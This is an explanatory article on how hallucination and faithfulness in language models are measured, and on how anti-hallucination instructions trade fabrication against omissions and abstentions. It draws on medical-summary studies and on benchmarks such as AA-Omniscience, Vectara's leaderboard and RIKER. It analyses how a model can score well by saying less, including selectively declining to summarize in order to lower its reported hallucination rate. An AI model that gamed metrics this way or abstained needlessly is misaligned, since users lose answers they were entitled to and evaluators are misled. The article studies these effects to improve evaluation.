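### Does a word limit make summaries more faithful?

A simpler way to remove claims is to ask for a shorter summary. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarize 100 Arabic texts, first with no limit and then in at most 50 words. Five models judged whether each summary was accurate. The paper reports that the limit reduced the share of unfaithful verdicts from 7.2% to 5.0% overall, and from 9.0% to 5.6% for summaries by Llama-3.1-70B.

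The paper also reports that Jais-70B, a model specialized in Arabic, became less faithful, going from 15.7% to 18.2%. But in the paper's tables, those figures are the share of summaries, by Jais and other models, that Jais judged unfaithful. As a summarizer, Jais scored 6.8% without the limit, and the researchers didn't test it with the limit.

The results look quite different when separated by judge. This table covers only the five models that wrote summaries under both conditions.

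| Judge | Marked unfaithful, no limit | Marked unfaithful, 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| All five | 7.3% | 5.0% |

The whole improvement comes from Llama's verdicts. Of the other four judges' 2,000 verdicts under each condition, 115 were "unfaithful" both with and without the word limit. Llama may have detected errors that the others missed, or it may have rated short texts more leniently. The study can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a word limit makes summaries more faithful.

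It also doesn't show what the summaries lost because of the limit. Alotaibi and colleagues measured completeness, the share of an article's claims that a summary supports, but they didn't compare it with and without the limit. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. Average completeness was 0.80 when ALLaM judged the summaries and 0.14 when GPT-4o judged them.

### What medical notes leave out

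Doctors increasingly use language models to write up consultations and summarize patients' records, and researchers have counted both omissions and fabrications in these texts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also reports a smaller gap in GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, of which 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, found that the average error had little potential for harm.

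A model can hallucinate less by leaving out information. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used intensive-care records, GPT-4 produced four hallucinations, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none. But those two models also wrote less complete summaries, and the researchers attribute their lack of hallucinations to the smaller number of facts they stated.

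Omissions are harder to find than fabrications. A reviewer can check for fabrications by comparing the summary's claims with the record, but finding omissions requires reading the whole record and deciding what mattered. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI note-taking tools most often omitted patients' personal circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported themselves.

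Lin and colleagues used doctors' summaries of 5,000 hospital stays to train a program to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include. For each new summary, the program picks the 100 most likely sentences, and a language model checks which of them are missing. They tested it on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and showed two doctors the ten most important suspected omissions from each. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed by at least one doctor. The count would be lower if both had to agree, but the result suggests that even a capable model leaves out several things a doctor would want to know.

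*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how an anti-hallucination instruction affects omissions. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and methods. Doctors checked every sentence and classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

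Across all 18 combinations, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
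|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model lists the facts before writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The structured and revised prompts both told the model "DO NOT ADD any content" that wasn't in the transcript, so comparing them doesn't show what effect that instruction had. The revised prompt added a new template, an instruction to be "highly detailed", and a requirement to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Major hallucinations and omissions both fell with the revised prompt, so a prompt can reduce fabrication without making notes less complete if it also specifies what to include.

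Having the model list the facts first made both kinds of error much more common, so an extra step does not always help, although listing facts in the model's own words is different from copying out quotations.

The revised prompt did less well against the original prompt in the researchers' product, reducing omissions but slightly increasing hallucinations, most of them minor. The researchers repeatedly revised their prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the best versions may do less well on new ones.

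## How is faithfulness measured, and can a model score well by saying less?

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study checked every sentence of every note. Few researchers can afford that for thousands of answers, so most benchmarks rely on a program to decide whether a source supports a claim. Take the shop's notice again, which gives an opening time of nine and a working day of eight hours, and suppose a model writes, "The shop closes at five." There are four common ways to check this claim:

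- An entailment model reads the notice and the claim and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. It is usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled.
- A question-based check turns the claim into a question ("When does the shop close?"), answers it from the notice alone and compares the result with "five".
- A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, receives the notice, the claim and written grading instructions.
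- Human annotators follow similar guidelines. Researchers often have several people label the same claim to see how far they agree.

The claim is faithful because it follows from the notice, but any of these methods could reject it because the notice never states a closing time. An entailment model may fail to combine the two facts, and a question-based check may find no answer in the notice to compare. A judge or an annotator can do the sum, but may still reject the claim if the guidelines require the source to state it outright.

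Some annotation schemes also let annotators label content "benign" if it isn't in the source but logic, common sense or general knowledge supports it, and "questionable" if reasonable people would disagree about it.

False alarms of this kind can make an anti-hallucination instruction look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the checker flags 20 of the answers, of which 10 are fabrications and 10 are valid inferences. The developer adds "do not infer anything", and the model declines the 10 questions that needed an inference. Flagged answers fall from 20 to 10, but the model still fabricates 10 answers and gives 10 fewer correct ones.

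### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers also miss hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a public list of results from March 2026, compares detectors on a set of answers with known hallucinations. Four of them scored as follows:

| Detector | Flagged answers that were hallucinated | Hallucinated answers that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% |
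| Lettuce | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% |

The first detector raised no false alarms but missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinated answers. If it flagged 5% of a model's answers and performed as it did here, the model's true hallucination rate would be about 19%.

Model judges can be inaccurate and biased. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a test in which RAGAS, a popular tool that uses a model judge to score RAG systems, had an average correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings. It also cites research that identified 12 biases in model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for a judge's own writing. A preference for length could hide the benefit of an instruction that makes answers shorter.

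One remedy is to show the judge examples that people have labelled. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues built a judge called FaithJudge this way because existing detectors had fallen short.

Even a fairly good checker distorts the size of an improvement. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of faithful ones. If the true share of unfaithful answers is $h$, the measured share is

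$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

With $s = 80\%$ and $f = 5\%$, a fall in the true rate of unfaithful answers from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 12.5% to 8.75%. An instruction that halved unfaithful answers would seem to have cut them by only 30%.

This calculation assumes that the checker is equally accurate with both prompts. But an instruction can change the kind of answer a model writes, for instance by making it hedge more or stay closer to the source's wording. If the checker is more or less accurate on those answers, part of the measured change comes from the checker. Researchers need to compare the checker's judgments with human judgments on answers from both prompts.

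### Three rates from the same answers

The result also depends on what the researchers divide by. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 14% of the answers it gave and 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The table adds two variations.

| Right / wrong / declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
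|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| 30 / 5 / 65 | 5% | 14% | 7% |

In the second row, the model has learned the answers to 20 questions that it used to decline. It makes no more errors than before, but the last figure doubles because its denominator counts fewer questions. In the third row, a program has randomly withheld half of the first model's answers, and two of the three figures fall sharply.

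Benchmarks use all three. OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, described earlier, gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. Vectara's leaderboard divides by the number of summaries a model actually wrote, and AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate divides by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. So a 10% rate on one can't be compared with a 10% rate on another.

### A penalty for wrong answers

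*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark scores models on both knowledge and caution. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

The main score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining adds nothing. A model scores zero if it declines every question or gets as many wrong as right. Answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct, which is the confidence threshold calculated earlier.

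In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how often two of these models were wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
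|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. It got about 22% of all questions wrong. Of the questions it got either right or wrong, about a quarter were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

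Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But its net score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46, which means Argon got fewer than half of the questions right. A developer who chose a model by hallucination rate alone would pick one that leaves most questions unanswered or only partly answered.

The company also uses these results in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. Guessing can still lower a model's score, even though accuracy counts double. The model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined would earn 9.75 of the 15 available points. If it guessed on ten of the questions it had declined and got five right, it would earn about 9.36.

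### Requiring the model to do the task

A penalty for errors works for short questions, but a benchmark for longer tasks needs another way to stop a model from scoring well with an empty answer.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. According to Google DeepMind (2024), model judges first reject responses that don't meet the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining ones. At launch the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company used three to reduce the effect of any judge favouring models from its own family, and tested how well the judges agreed with human raters.

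A model that avoided unsupported claims by writing nothing useful would fail the first check. Among responses that pass it, shorter ones still have an advantage, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a response with 10 claims passes the second check about 90% of the time and one with 50 claims about 61% of the time. The longer response gets no extra credit, even though it may be far more useful.

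Google DeepMind (December 2025) published results for 15 models on a wider FACTS suite, which combines an updated version of this test with tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8% across the four. The average doesn't show how faithful a model is to a supplied document, because a model may do well from memory and badly with a document, or the reverse. The suite also has separate verdicts on whether a response covers the expected facts and whether it contradicts them. Gemini models tended to cover more, while GPT models contradicted less.

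Vectara, a company that sells tools for RAG systems, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models hallucinate when they summarize articles. An entailment-style checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate rather than counting it as a failure. It therefore also publishes each model's answer rate, along with the average length of its summaries.

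The answer rate is important because the hallucination rate leaves out articles the model didn't properly summarize. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's table from August 2025, lists Kimi-K2-Instruct with a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%. The test had about 1,000 articles at that time, so the model hallucinated in about 10 summaries and didn't properly summarize about 105 articles. If it had summarized those too, its hallucination rate could have been from 1% to 11.5%.

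Vectara later moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, and its chart of the 25 best models at launch in late 2025 excluded any with an answer rate below 95%. A model could still lower its hallucination rate somewhat by declining selectively. If it would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries, it could decline 5 of those 10 articles, and its rate would be 5 in 95, or 5.3%.

The average summary length is only weak evidence of how much the summaries leave out, and Vectara's prompt already limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.

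On the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and several other strong models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. These are launch results, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested. The reasoning models may have higher rates because they draw more conclusions of their own. The prompt forbids this ("Do not infer"), so a sound inference breaks the rules as much as an invented fact does.

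The prompt is itself a detailed anti-hallucination instruction that also forbids using internal knowledge and supplies a fixed sentence for declining. Every model on the leaderboard receives it, so the scores show how models compare when given such an instruction, but not whether the instruction helps.

### Finding facts and inventing them

Roig's benchmark, RIKER, grades responses without a model judge. A program fills a database with invented tenants, employees and sales agents, then uses templates to turn it into leases, staff evaluations and sales reports. The correct answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and the program can grade responses against it.

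About half of the questions ask for a fact from one document, and another 40% require combining facts from several. The remaining 10% are unanswerable because they ask about people who don't appear in the documents or about missing details, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. RIKER's grounding score is the share of single-document questions that a model answers correctly. Its fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model fails to recognize as unanswerable. The table shows four of the 24 models that Roig tested with 128,000 tokens of documents.

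| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 94.8% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8% | 32.9% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 32.1% | 96.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 found most of the facts and the tiny Llama model found hardly any, but they fabricated at almost the same rate, so a test of fabrication alone would rate them as roughly equal. DeepSeek-V3 also found about as many facts as GLM-4.5, which fabricated about a quarter as often, and a test of fact-finding alone would miss that difference.

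Combining the two scores can hide the difference. Roig also reports a "faithfulness" score that covers both kinds of question. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.3%, which looks high because only about one in six of the questions were unanswerable. If half had been, the same performance would have produced a score of about 79%.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) repeated the test on a larger scale with 35 open-weight models. Given 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly equal grounding scores of 91.5% and 90.2%, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama to 49.5%.

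These are best-case figures, since Roig picked the most favourable temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens) for each model and score. The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.2%, and the median was about 25%. Fabrication generally rose with document length. None of the 11 models that could handle 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%.

Roig argues against always setting the temperature to zero, partly because a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. But this result slightly favours zero, because the study tried three higher settings, and one of them would have had the lowest rate in about 68 combinations if temperature made no difference. A better reason to avoid zero is that, with long documents, several models were much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly at that setting.

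The studies also show how much fabrication rates vary by chance. Qwen3-235B had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same type, even at a temperature of zero. In the earlier study, its rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of questions about the same documents. If the rate is two percentage points lower with an instruction, or seven points lower when the questions also change, the instruction might have had no effect.

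RIKER varies the model, the length and the temperature, but not the wording of the prompt. Like Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's extraction score, its grounding score doesn't separate wrong answers from needless abstentions. If it did, RIKER would be well suited to testing an anti-hallucination instruction.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

Two studies can disagree about an instruction even if their models behave identically. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. The papers used four main definitions:

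| Definition | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied text | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Suppose the right year is 1915, and an instruction changes a model's answer from "1912" to "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912". The instruction has removed a hallucination by the second definition but not by the first. Kim and colleagues prefer the second. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work.

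The review also looked at whether researchers had checked if errors persisted when the prompt changed, but it reports this only for the 31 papers that defined hallucination as a factual error and took some account of uncertainty. About half of these (18% of all 91 papers) had checked. The rest (16% of all papers) either hadn't or had no reason to. The count covers any rewording of a prompt, so it doesn't show how many papers tested an anti-hallucination instruction.

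Kim and colleagues tested the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" on trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had initially answered wrongly. They asked each question again, varying the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness. The original instructions all required an answer, and the researchers then added this one.

| How the model responded across all versions | Without the added instruction | With it |
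|---|---|---|
| Correct at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never correct, but expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Confidently wrong every time | 36% | 4% |

A single expression of doubt is enough to move a question from the bottom row to the middle one, even if the model was confidently wrong in every other version. The large drop in persistent errors therefore shows that permission to decline can bring out some doubt about most of these questions, but not how reliably it does so.

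The test also couldn't detect lost correct answers. Once a model had answered a question correctly in any version, later abstentions didn't change the question's category. Questions the model got right at the start weren't in the table.

The same paper found a problem with automatic detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. With the added instruction, seven such detectors gave questions in the middle row an average hallucination score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 in each of the other two rows. The detectors varied widely, but the pattern suggests that some of them could count "I don't know" as a hallucination, which would make an instruction that worked look like a failure. The detectors also missed about half of the errors on questions that the models still got confidently wrong every time.

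### What a study of an instruction should report

A reader can judge whether an anti-hallucination instruction reduced fabrication, and what it cost, only if the study reports at least the following:

- The full text of both prompts, which should be identical apart from the instruction. A third prompt with an irrelevant sentence in its place would show whether any addition has the same effect.
- The number of answerable and unanswerable questions and, for each prompt, the number of correct answers, wrong answers, correct abstentions and false abstentions. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.
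- For answers from memory, the model's best guess whenever it declined.
- For summaries and long answers, the share of important facts included as well as the share of claims supported.
- How often the checker agreed with people on answers from each prompt, and how it treated valid inferences, hedged claims and "I don't know".
- The model's version, the temperature, and how much the results varied between repeated runs and between different wordings of the instruction.
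- Enough questions to detect the cost as well as the benefit. If each prompt gets its own questions, a study needs about 430 unanswerable ones per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fabrication from 10% to 5%. Detecting a rise in false abstentions from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 answerable ones. Using the same questions with both prompts usually reduces these numbers.
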